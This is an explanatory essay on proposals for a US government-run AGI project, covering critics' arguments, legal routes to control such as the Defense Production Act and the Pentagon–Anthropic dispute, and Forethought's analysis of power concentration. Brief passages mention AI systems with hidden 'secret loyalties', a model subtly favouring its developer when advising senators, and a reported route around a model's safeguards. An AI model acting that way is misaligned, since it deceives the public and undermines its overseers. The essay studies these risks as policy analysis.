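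Futerman then argued that a national project would undermine Aschenbrenner's plan to use some of the American lead for safety work. Officials who believe they are racing for national survival are unlikely to give up any of that lead, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed. A rival that expected American superintelligence to neutralize its nuclear deterrent would also have a reason to attack before it was ready.

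The word count is weak evidence, and ten cases that differ in many ways can't establish a law. The argument about the lead is stronger because it relies only on Aschenbrenner's own assumptions about what is at stake. One of Futerman's complaints was that a national race would make an international project like MAGIC impossible, so he did not oppose all centralization. He also thought that treating AGI as an emergency for all humanity would probably be safer in the long run than ordinary politics, although such an emergency would also give somebody extraordinary powers.

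The next day Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, criticized the AI safety community itself. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that whatever its motives, it tends to do things that increase its own power, such as raising money, gaining influence in governments and trying to control which values AI systems have. Outsiders can't verify good intentions, so they resist anyone who seems to be accumulating power.

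Ngo recommended work that is easier for outsiders to trust, including mechanisms to stop power from becoming too concentrated even after AGI arrives. He also warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will be drawn towards controlling everyone who might spoil the plan. MAGIC, which he didn't mention, fits his description well because it seeks safety by forbidding everybody else to build advanced AI. Will Aldred replied that the community should also get better at winning power struggles, which he admitted would be uncooperative.

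### Cotton-Barratt's case against a single project

In September 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote an essay that treated human power as the central danger. He compared a successful single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is powerful enough to control the world and corrupts people who try to use it for good. He said he deliberately gave only one side, because people with a chance to gain power have plenty of incentive to notice the benefits but little to notice the harm.

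One of Cotton-Barratt's objections applies even if the project's leaders behave well. A project that gained enough power to take over the world would leave every other country, organization and person at its mercy. Some of them might be happy with the results, but he thinks they would still have been wronged, just as being a slave is bad even if the master is kind. He contrasts this with persuading people or selling them things, which leaves them free to refuse.

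Cotton-Barratt also expects power to make leaders worse. Most people behave decently partly because they need cooperation from others who have about as much power as they do. Someone who no longer needs anybody is free of that pressure. A project with enormous power would also attract people who want that power for themselves. Extending a familiar argument about AI, Cotton-Barratt says we should be as unwilling to hand the universe to a human as we are to hand it to any AI system we know how to build.

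This account of corruption is plausible, but the essay offers little evidence for it. In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt says he arrived at it by thinking the question through and asking language models about prominent theories. He doesn't estimate how likely abuse would be, so readers can't judge from the essay whether the danger outweighs the urn argument.

He considers ways to reduce the danger. Having several projects would help, though three projects could collude. An international coalition would be better than one country, but if AI advanced quickly, citizens might have no real chance to approve or oversee it. A central project could train the most powerful models and license many companies to adapt and sell them. Whoever ran the project could still favour some companies, so it would need careful oversight.

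Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that separate AGI projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards, and that a single project might be the best option. But he feared that people might do "atrocious things" and justify them to themselves as "safer", a fear that applies as much to the people who proposed MAGIC as to a president.

### Remorse after the commission's report

On November 19, 2024, the day the commission published its recommendation, Larks (2024) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people concerned about AI safety belong to it. The next morning, a user called sapphire wrote that they had "spent all day crying about this". Sapphire thought that an arms race was about the least safe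 approach and that the community had contributed to it by being "totally careless and self aggrandizing".

Michael Dickens, another commenter in the thread, thought the commission's recommendations were very bad but didn't feel that he had contributed to them. A user called akash asked what work from the movement had ever argued for an arms race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that a good part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community, and doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without it.

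That answer may well be right about Aschenbrenner, but it supports a weaker charge than sapphire's. One participant in the discussion remarked that physicists in the 1930s trained the people who built the bomb. That did not make all of those physicists responsible for it. Another critic went further and said that the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so nobody should be shocked when some of them decided to build it first. Someone fairly asked in reply whether people who believed this should have lied.

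Many AI policy specialists had supported export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Karthik Tadepalli called the controls a declaration of hostility that was enough to start an arms race. Habryka wouldn't go that far, but said he had considered the work on export controls harmful at the time. If they are right, some safety advocates helped build the rivalry that the commission used to justify a national project.

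The recommendation did not include AI safety work, which also alarmed one reader. The reader noted that the safety testing on the commission's list was for consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

### What drove the change

As late as October 2024, a "Manhattan Project" for AI could mean two opposite things. Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people were asking for one "either to advance it or to ensure" that safety constrained its development. A month later the commission asked for a programme "dedicated to racing". Some people still wanted the project to be about safety. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal agreed with the commission that the country needed a Manhattan Project, but called for it to pursue several lines of alignment research at once. Even that article said the US would keep its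 technological edge.

By then, anyone who supported a national project for safety reasons risked contributing to an arms race. This risk seems to have pushed researchers away from the idea. That is an inference, but the forum reactions support it, since nearly all of them are about arms races, and so does the case of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In a Lawfare interview about *Superintelligence Strategy*, his paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, he described the Manhattan Project proposal as a plan for the US to increase its lead and then build superintelligence. In March 2025 he warned against such a project in The Economist (Center for AI Safety, *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*, 2025).

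Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made the question of who would command a national project more concrete, because writers could now consider a particular president instead of a typical one. The day after the commission's report, David Mathers suggested that the report might matter less than the fact that Ivanka Trump had shared Aschenbrenner's essay, because he thought her father judged things by personal loyalty. Another writer had been drafting a comparison of one project with several, but dropped it after reading a comment about the sort of person Trump might choose to lead on AI, and "quit weighing the upsides against that huge downside".

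But that writer was worried about recklessness rather than tyranny. He expected Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers of AI and who would lose control of it. Ngo and Cotton-Barratt had published their warnings about concentrated power before the election, so the election can't have started those warnings. At most, it made an existing argument easier to picture and gave people who mainly feared losing control of AI a reason to oppose a national project.

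A third cause was that researchers began to treat power grabs by people as a danger separate from power grabs by AI. A small group did much of this work. Cotton-Barratt thanked Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for discussion or comments on his essay, and they thanked him when they wrote Forethought's paper, in which they tentatively guessed that centralization would be bad because it would concentrate power. Davidson and Hadshar also helped write Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, illegitimate seizures of power in which AI does work that once needed many willing people. Futerman worked with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis on *The Manhattan Trap*, in which they argue that racing to superintelligence would be self-defeating. The arguments in these papers may be good, but the people behind them overlap so much that the papers are weaker evidence of a broad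 shift than their number suggests.

### Who changed their minds

The clearest retraction comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he writes that he "didn't take concentration of power seriously enough as a problem". He used to believe that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power, and he thinks there is a real alternative in which power never becomes so concentrated.

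Kokotajlo also changed his mind about openness. He used to fear that publicity about AGI would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He isn't fully confident in any of this.

His retraction only partly fits the story of a turn against centralization, because he renounced secrecy and the hope that good people would reach AGI first, not centralization itself. In the scenario he fears most, a private company builds AGI in secret with help from a few people in the White House, which could happen without any merger or public ownership. The timing may not fit either. When he published the post on April 18, 2025, he said it had been in his drafts for the past year. If the first draft already included his change of mind, that change came before Aschenbrenner's essay, the commission's report and the election, so none of them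 can have caused it.

The others are harder to count as converts. Tabarrok disputed a forecast. Futerman opposed a national race while leaving room for an international project, and Cotton-Barratt gave one side of a question that he left open. The MAGIC paper needed no retraction when the commission called for a race, since its plan would have outlawed an American project along with everyone else's. Forum users gave Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* 238 points and Tabarrok's post 53, which suggests that Futerman's argument found a larger audience. But users also vote for posts they just find interesting, and Futerman's was mainly about racing, so the totals don't show how many had come to fear a dictatorship.

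Some people still supported a single project. Some readers of Forethought's paper defended centralization, and one remarked that nobody would want more countries or groups to have other weapons of mass destruction. Hastings-Woodhouse spent part of 2025 working out how to make a centralized project safer. In July 2026, the essay *All Watched Over* still discussed the view that safety requires the government, a "safety conscious" company or an aligned AI to control AI.

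That same month Kokotajlo's organization proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo had lost faith in good people reaching it first, but he still wanted to slow down. Hogarth and the MAGIC paper had proposed a single project in 2023 for the same reason.

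## How the government could take control of AI development

The US government could gain control of frontier AI development through contracts, existing laws, pressure on companies to merge, or a new law that nationalized them. The president or an agency can start most of these without a new law from Congress.

| Route | Who can start it | What Congress must do | What a court could review | What a company can refuse |
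|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | An agency | Provide the money | Whether the agency obeyed purchasing law or unlawfully punished a company | The contract |
| Security requirements | An agency | Nothing new if an existing law or a contract covers them | Whether a law or the contract supports them | Contract conditions, by giving up the contract |
| Priority orders | The president, usually through an agency | Keep the Defense Production Act in force and fund the purchases | Whether the order fits the act and its regulations | Orders for things it doesn't supply, in most cases |
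| Allocation of scarce goods | The president | Keep the act in force | Whether the act reaches that far | Little, unless a court blocks the order |
| Emergency powers | The president, by declaring an emergency | Nothing | Whether an emergency law covers the action | Little, unless a court blocks the order |
| Negotiated merger | The companies or officials | Nothing, unless the deal needs public money | Whether the merger breaks antitrust law | The merger |
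| Public ownership by statute | Congress | Pass a law and pay the owners | Whether the law is constitutional and the price fair | Only the price |

### Contracts and security requirements

An agency can offer a frontier company money, computing capacity and classified work in exchange for influence over what it builds. A contract could give officials enough control over training and the finished model's weights to make the project government-led. Congress votes on the agency's budget but rarely on individual contracts.

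The same contract can require staff to hold security clearances or researchers to work in approved buildings. The government needs a law to impose such rules on a company that doesn't want the contract. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) rates export controls and conditions on federal funding among the more promising powers that agencies already have.

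The Trump administration has so far mostly relied on arrangements that are voluntary on paper. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing for frontier models. It instead invited companies to give the government access to new models through a 30-day process before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Several AI executives reportedly now think officials expect early access even if no law requires it.

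Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. Officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. According to the Cairo Review, officials, cloud providers and AI companies improvised the decision together, and it remains unclear who had the authority to make it. That matters legally because a company can challenge an order in court, but not a request it went along with.

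### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how freely a company can refuse the government's terms. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted those limits, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

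Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, according to Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The last two threats are hard to reconcile. The label treats Claude as a danger to the military, while an order under the act would treat it as essential, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

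Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court record, Hegseth made the formal finding on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company says the label cost it billions of dollars in business.

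The courts have so far split over the two labels Hegseth gave Anthropic, each under a different law. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one label, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions could shut down during a military operation.

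The outcome surprised some lawyers. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) had called the label political theatre in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

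Anthropic kept its model and its two restrictions, so the government did not take control of the company. But refusing the Pentagon's terms harmed the company and did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on those terms. By February other leading companies had reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. A government that wants to build AGI by contract needs only one capable company to agree. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the next company that thinks about refusing will have to take into account what happened to Anthropic.

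### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and the president can use it without a new vote. Its main powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them. The latest extension is part of a stopgap funding law, according to *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a bulletin from the trade group ASA. In early December 2026, the act was due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

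The act's most familiar power is the priority order, which the congressional commission wanted to use for AI through a DX rating. A priority order for Claude would give the Pentagon the same product other customers buy, but sooner. Agencies use this power routinely, and Rozenshtein considers it well established.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. These powers are much broader, and courts have hardly tested them. The government used allocation to ration metals such as copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, so its lawyers would probably tell it to comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order.

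In Anthropic's case, the legal argument depended on whether the Pentagon was asking for an existing product, because the regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell such a service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the wording on allocation slightly favours the government. He thinks an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order would also raise the unsettled free speech question of whether a company expresses its own values when it trains a model.

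By the same reasoning, the act is a poor tool for seizing a model. Frontier companies generally sell access to their best models but keep the weights, so an order to hand over the weights would require them to supply something they don't sell. An order to train AGI to the government's design would be even further from what they sell. The government could demand computing capacity much more easily, because cloud companies rent it out every day.

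Suppose that cloud companies have 300,000 advanced chips to rent, that training a frontier model takes 100,000, and that the government places priority orders for 240,000 on behalf of one contractor. The remaining 60,000 chips are too few for a frontier training run, even though the other AI companies still own their weights and other assets and nobody has banned them from training. The president might also use the allocation power to direct any data centres those companies own. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act appears to permit such a de facto ban on rival projects, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

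The dispute is partly about how courts read broad words in old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on that doctrine when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A rival AI company would argue that Congress gave the president a way to supply the military and never mentioned choosing which company may build AGI. The government would reply that Congress wrote this act specifically to let the president direct the economy.

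The act also limits when the president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in another way without serious disruption. Advanced chips might well qualify. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such findings, so this limit may restrain a president less than it seems.

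Some members of Congress want tighter rules. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would generally stop the president from controlling civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. But a rival that went a year without enough chips could fall too far behind to recover. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that allocation might be better reserved for emergencies. That would limit how often a president used the power, but a president might call an AGI race an emergency.

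A president may not need to win any of these arguments. Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be useful to the Pentagon, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour before a judge hears the case. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, accused Hegseth of turning the act into a tool "to extort American companies".

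### Emergency powers and the steel seizure

A president who declares a national emergency gains powers that Congress has reserved for emergencies. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that decision, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The strongest of these laws for AI is probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Bullock et al. list among the promising options. It lets the president block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. That could cover imported chips, foreign investors and overseas customers. It would not clearly let him take an American company's model weights, and the Supreme Court showed in the tariff ruling that it is willing to limit what presidents do under this law. Bullock et al. consider a section of the Communications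 Act of 1934 less promising. It gives the president some control over communications equipment in a war or emergency.

A president who found no suitable law could claim that the Constitution gave him the power. Harry Truman tried this in 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons. On April 8 he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which did nothing, and the companies sued.

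The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither allowed this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses in labour disputes, but decided against it. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the laws that did allow some seizures. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

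Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain.

A priority order for cloud computing would fall in Jackson's strongest category, because Congress wrote that power into the Defense Production Act. Using the act's allocation power to shut down rival AGI projects would be more doubtful, and its legality would depend on whether judges thought the act's broad language covered it. Seizing a frontier company would have the weakest legal basis. The act originally let presidents requisition property if they paid for it, but that power lapsed in 1953. A court could reasonably conclude that Congress knows how to grant such a power and has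 chosen for more than 70 years not to renew it.

*Youngstown* is good evidence that courts can stop a president in wartime, but it would protect AI companies less well than it protected steelmakers. The mills' owners sued immediately, the court ruled within eight weeks, and Truman could then return the mills. An agency that had copied a model's weights could return the original file and keep a copy. A judge could order the agency to delete every copy, but the company would struggle to verify that it had. Courts also can't intervene unless someone sues, and a company that agrees to the government's demands under pressure probably won't.

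### Mergers and public ownership

A negotiated merger avoids most of this litigation because the companies consent. Either the companies or the White House could propose one, and Congress would have to vote only if the deal needed public money. Any company could refuse, although the Anthropic dispute suggests that the government might retaliate.

Forethought cites antitrust law as a reason to expect several AGI projects, because it normally discourages monopolies. The law offers less protection when the government itself wants AI companies to merge, because the federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, could decline to challenge the merger. State attorneys general or harmed competitors could still sue, and a judge could block it.

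The government could also buy shares. It has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies. Control would depend on a stake's voting rights, and a small holding may give officials no say over a training run. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the use of the Defense Production Act to make equity investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

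Full public ownership would require an act of Congress, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fairly. Anthropic alone was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That equals nearly four years of spending at the peak rate of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, scaled to today's economy. A company would have to comply with a valid law, but it could contest the price in court.

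Nationalization has appeared in proposed legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The Cairo Review found the same phrase in a later draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and read it as an early sign of contingency planning. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not itself authorize anyone to take over a company. Some on the left want public ownership for different reasons.

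Nationalizing an AI lab by law might not give the government a working lab. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier company, assumes that a determined government can rewrite any law that stands in its way. jhallard sees keeping the lab working afterwards as the harder problem, because AI labs are "fickle and temperamental beasts" rather than steel foundries. Congress can transfer model weights and buildings, but the researchers can resign. Their resignations will matter less once AI does most of their work.

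### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The main alternative forecast is soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control over AI companies through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning them. Officials might begin by requiring reports and security checks, later require government approval for large training runs, and eventually put their own people on a company's board. They would take each new step when the previous one no longer seemed enough, and would buy or seize a company only as a last resort.

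The Cairo Review thinks the government has already begun to take control of AI development. It expects the government to move from seeing what companies are building, to setting conditions on training and release, to running classified projects with them. This could speed up if a model shows alarming capabilities, officials learn about a major training run too late, the military comes to depend on frontier AI, or China makes a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner also expects frightening events to push officials into action, so the two forecasts differ mainly over how far the government would then go.

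They also use terms differently. A heavily controlled private industry could closely resemble the defence contracting that Aschenbrenner would count as a national project, so soft nationalization might prove him right. The term "soft nationalization" can also be applied too broadly. Drug companies need federal approval for their products, but few people would call them nationalized. A clearer test is whether officials control both the training and the finished model, and the government's known dealings with frontier companies in 2026 do not meet it.

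The Pentagon dispute gives mixed support to Tabarrok's view that the government will remain a customer of AI companies, as it has with electricity. Hegseth wanted better terms from Anthropic and didn't try to buy or seize the company. But Anthropic, unlike an electricity company, set limits on how the military could use its product. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to take control of one, but competition between suppliers made that unnecessary.

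Forethought examined another reason to think a single project is inevitable, which is that training may become too expensive for more than one company. Its answer depends on how revenue compares with cost. Suppose AGI brings in 250 a year in total and each company must spend 100 on training. A single company makes a profit of 150. Two companies splitting the revenue equally each earn 125 and keep 25 after paying for training, so both can stay in business. With three companies, each earns about 83 and loses money. In general, the number of equal companies the market can support is total revenue divided by the cost of training, rounded down.

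The example leaves out price cuts and unequal market shares. If two companies cut prices until total revenue falls to 180, each earns 90 and loses 10 after spending 100 on training. Companies also rarely divide a market equally, and one that took 70% of the original 250 would leave its rival with only 75. The example therefore shows that expensive training needn't produce a monopoly, but not that a second company would survive. Two companies would also spend 200 on training where one would spend 100. Forethought replies that markets don't always produce the cheapest arrangement, and that competition might lead to enough innovation to justify the extra cost.

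A monopoly could also arise if one company automated AI research and improved its systems so quickly that nobody could catch up. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks policy could prevent it. The leader might have to accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. These measures would keep competitors in business, but only a government could impose them on a company that powerful. Selling weights would also increase the risk of theft, because more companies would hold them.

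Forethought also argues that the government can be deeply involved in AGI without merging the projects, for example by signing defence contracts with several companies. This is the strongest reply to Aschenbrenner, because it also addresses his security argument. A severe crisis could still lead a president to demand a single project. The outcome would depend on how many companies agreed and how quickly the others could challenge the demand in court.

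## How merging companies into one project concentrates power

An AI company that joins a national project brings its computers, researchers and model weights, and it stops being a competitor. In a paper on centralization that Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Davidson and Hadshar analysed how losing competitors would change the distribution of power. No other work addresses the question as directly, but they call the paper a rough research note, and it relies on argument rather than data.

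They define centralization as merging the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. They mostly use "Western" to mean American, because they expect no serious contender outside the US and China if AGI arrives soon. Davidson later gave a narrower definition, under which development is centralized if only one project does pre-training, the large first stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Under that definition, development by several companies with strict government licences is not centralized, even if an official can veto every large training run.

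### Losing the rivals

A merger puts several companies' resources under one management, so the new project is more powerful than any one of them was. It also removes rivals that might have exposed the project's abuses, since they had the technical skill to recognize an abuse and a reason to look for one. Suppose a developer's AI gives senators advice that subtly favours the developer. A rival's researchers could test the model, compare its answers with their own model's, and publish the results to win customers. After a merger, those researchers would work for the developer. University scientists and civil servants might still want to investigate, but fewer of them would have the skill and computing power to do it.

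Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a company abuses its AI and each of its three rivals independently has a 30% chance of exposing the abuse. All three would miss it about 34% of the time (0.7³), so at least one would expose it about 66% of the time. If all four companies merge, there are no rivals left to expose it. Staff, journalists and inspectors still could, but they could have done so before the merger too.

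Real rivals would not be independent. They may rent computers from the same cloud company, use the same testing methods and so miss the same things, or depend on the same government for contracts and hesitate to accuse it of anything. Suppose that no rival would notice or dare to report half of all abuses, and that each rival has a 60% chance of exposing each of the rest. Each rival still exposes 30% of abuses overall, but the chance that all three miss one rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³, or about 53%. If the rivals always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 70%, the same as with one rival.

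The number of companies is a poor measure of how well they check each other unless they are also independent of each other. A government that signed similar defence contracts with every frontier company could weaken that check without reducing the number of companies. Rivals can also usually test only the models a developer sells, so they would probably miss the abuse of a model it used only in-house.

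The calculation also overstates how much competition helps, because it covers only one wrongdoer, while four companies have four sets of leaders who might abuse their AI. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that fierce competition might even make it easier to install secret loyalties (hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or group), because a chief executive could cite the race as a reason to skip internal checks. On balance, they still think secret loyalties would probably be easier to hide in a single project.

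### Losing access to the best AI

Competition "incentivizes selling better products sooner to more people for less money", as Forethought puts it. A single project would have no competitors to keep up with, so people outside it would probably get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. If AI could do the work of thousands of lawyers, analysts and engineers, a court or newspaper with an older model would struggle to check an administration that had the latest one.

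One reader objected that a monopoly also has an incentive to make money. A single project could charge far more than its AI cost to run, and it might have to if the government didn't want to pay for training. Hadshar replied that the project could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep its best ones for itself, which would help it stay ahead. The reader accepted most of this but still found the paper slightly misleading, because the project would have a strong incentive to sell its best AI, even if it had a stronger incentive to keep it. This correction is fair because a merger removes competitive pressure but not the profit motive, although that motive would be weaker for a project funded by Congress than for a company.

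The same reader pointed out that competition might not make companies sell access to their models either. Suppose setting up the service costs $10 million, and a company makes $100 million if it is the only seller. If several companies sell, they cut prices until nobody makes a profit, and each loses its $10 million. Expecting this, they might all decide not to sell, even without an agreement. The reader thought this unlikely, partly because the first company to sell keeps some advantage (as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, even after Claude became as good or better) and partly because companies rarely leave a profitable service unoffered. So far, frontier companies have kept selling access to their models.

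Another reader thought the paper overemphasized access, arguing that most capabilities spread eventually, people can wait a few more years, and totalitarianism is a much greater danger. Davidson answered that the concern was a massive imbalance of power between people who have AI and people who don't, not a few years' delay in enjoying its benefits. Hadshar added that even a short period of such imbalance would make totalitarianism significantly more likely.

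### Losing independence from the government

Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are. But officials have limited time and there is only one president, so the White House could not be closely involved in all of six projects, though it probably would be in a single one. That project would gain government resources unrelated to AI, which could include police, spies and money, and the project and the government would each be less free to oppose the other.

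AI companies and the government can currently oppose each other. The government can investigate and prosecute a company, and Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court in 2026, with mixed results. The head of a national project who owed the job to the president would be unlikely to sue, and a president who relied on the project's AI would have less reason to investigate it. Merging three companies and the government might also reduce the number of organizations that anyone trying to seize power has to win over or defeat from four to one.

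This argument probably applies more strongly to a national project than the argument about access does, because it doesn't depend on what the project sells or at what price. It does depend on the project's legal form, since a contractor would keep more independence than a government laboratory. It also assumes that separate companies are independent of the government, which is less true if most of their income comes from the Pentagon.

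*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in defence of having several developers, warns that if one organization holds ultimate power, people inside it will compete intensely to lead it, and such contests often favour the ruthless. Rival companies have power struggles too, but the winner controls only one company.

### Why rules are weaker than rivals

A government could try to restrain a single project in the ways that competition otherwise would. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could require the project to publish its capabilities and risk assessments, limit its ties to the rest of the government, and forbid it from earning money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

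Davidson and Hadshar think these restraints would help, but less than real rivals would, because the restraints would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that sells a worse product than its rivals loses customers even if no official punishes it. A rule against lobbying works only if someone enforces it, and the project's leaders could press for an exemption, cite an emergency or ignore the rule. The more powerful the project became, the harder it would be to make it obey. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed more detailed safeguards four months after their update.

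Hadshar later took the same concern further in *AGI and World Government*, a January 2026 Forethought note written with the philosopher William MacAskill. They describe what they call a speculative scenario, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the whole world. The project might hand power back, perhaps by giving the model weights to political leaders or releasing them to everyone, but only if it chose to.

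Competition also depends on policy, because antitrust officials have to block mergers and a president has to leave rival companies alone. It would stop restraining a company that got far enough ahead of the others. But competition is still harder to remove than a rule inside a single project. Someone would have to buy, shut down or get far ahead of several organizations that want to survive, and the public would probably notice, whereas an official could waive a rule in a memo that nobody outside the project ever saw.

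### The verdict and its seven doubts

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad. They guess that it is "probably net bad" and say that no one should be very confident it would be good. They think concentrated power could destroy much of the value of the future. It could let a small group seize permanent control, and even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in what the future looks like. They expect only modest benefits from centralizing, because they think regulation could restrain much of the domestic race and China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up.

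They also list seven ways in which their guess could be wrong.

| Doubt | How they could be wrong | Their view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The government might be able to protect one project from spies but not several | They see no reason in principle why it couldn't protect several, but they aren't experts |
| Domestic racing | Without a merger, regulation might fail to restrain the race between American companies | Good regulation is hard, especially in such a new field |
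| Racing with China | China might speed up less than the US, so the American lead would grow | This could happen if China lacks computing power or the US merges its projects unusually well |
| Design | There might be robust ways to make a single project share its AI and to prevent coups | They have seen nothing very convincing |
| Weighing the dangers | AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology might matter more than concentrated power | They doubt it but haven't modelled it |
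| What is achievable | A very good single project might be possible, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad | This is plausible, but either arrangement needs a competent government |
| Inevitability | Centralization might happen whatever anyone prefers | They are not convinced |

A government competent enough to run one national project well could probably also regulate several companies well. It is therefore unfair to compare a well-run project with today's badly regulated race, or wisely regulated companies with a project that a tyrant has captured. Forethought concludes that the gap between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them, and recommends work that would help in either case, such as preventing secret loyalties.

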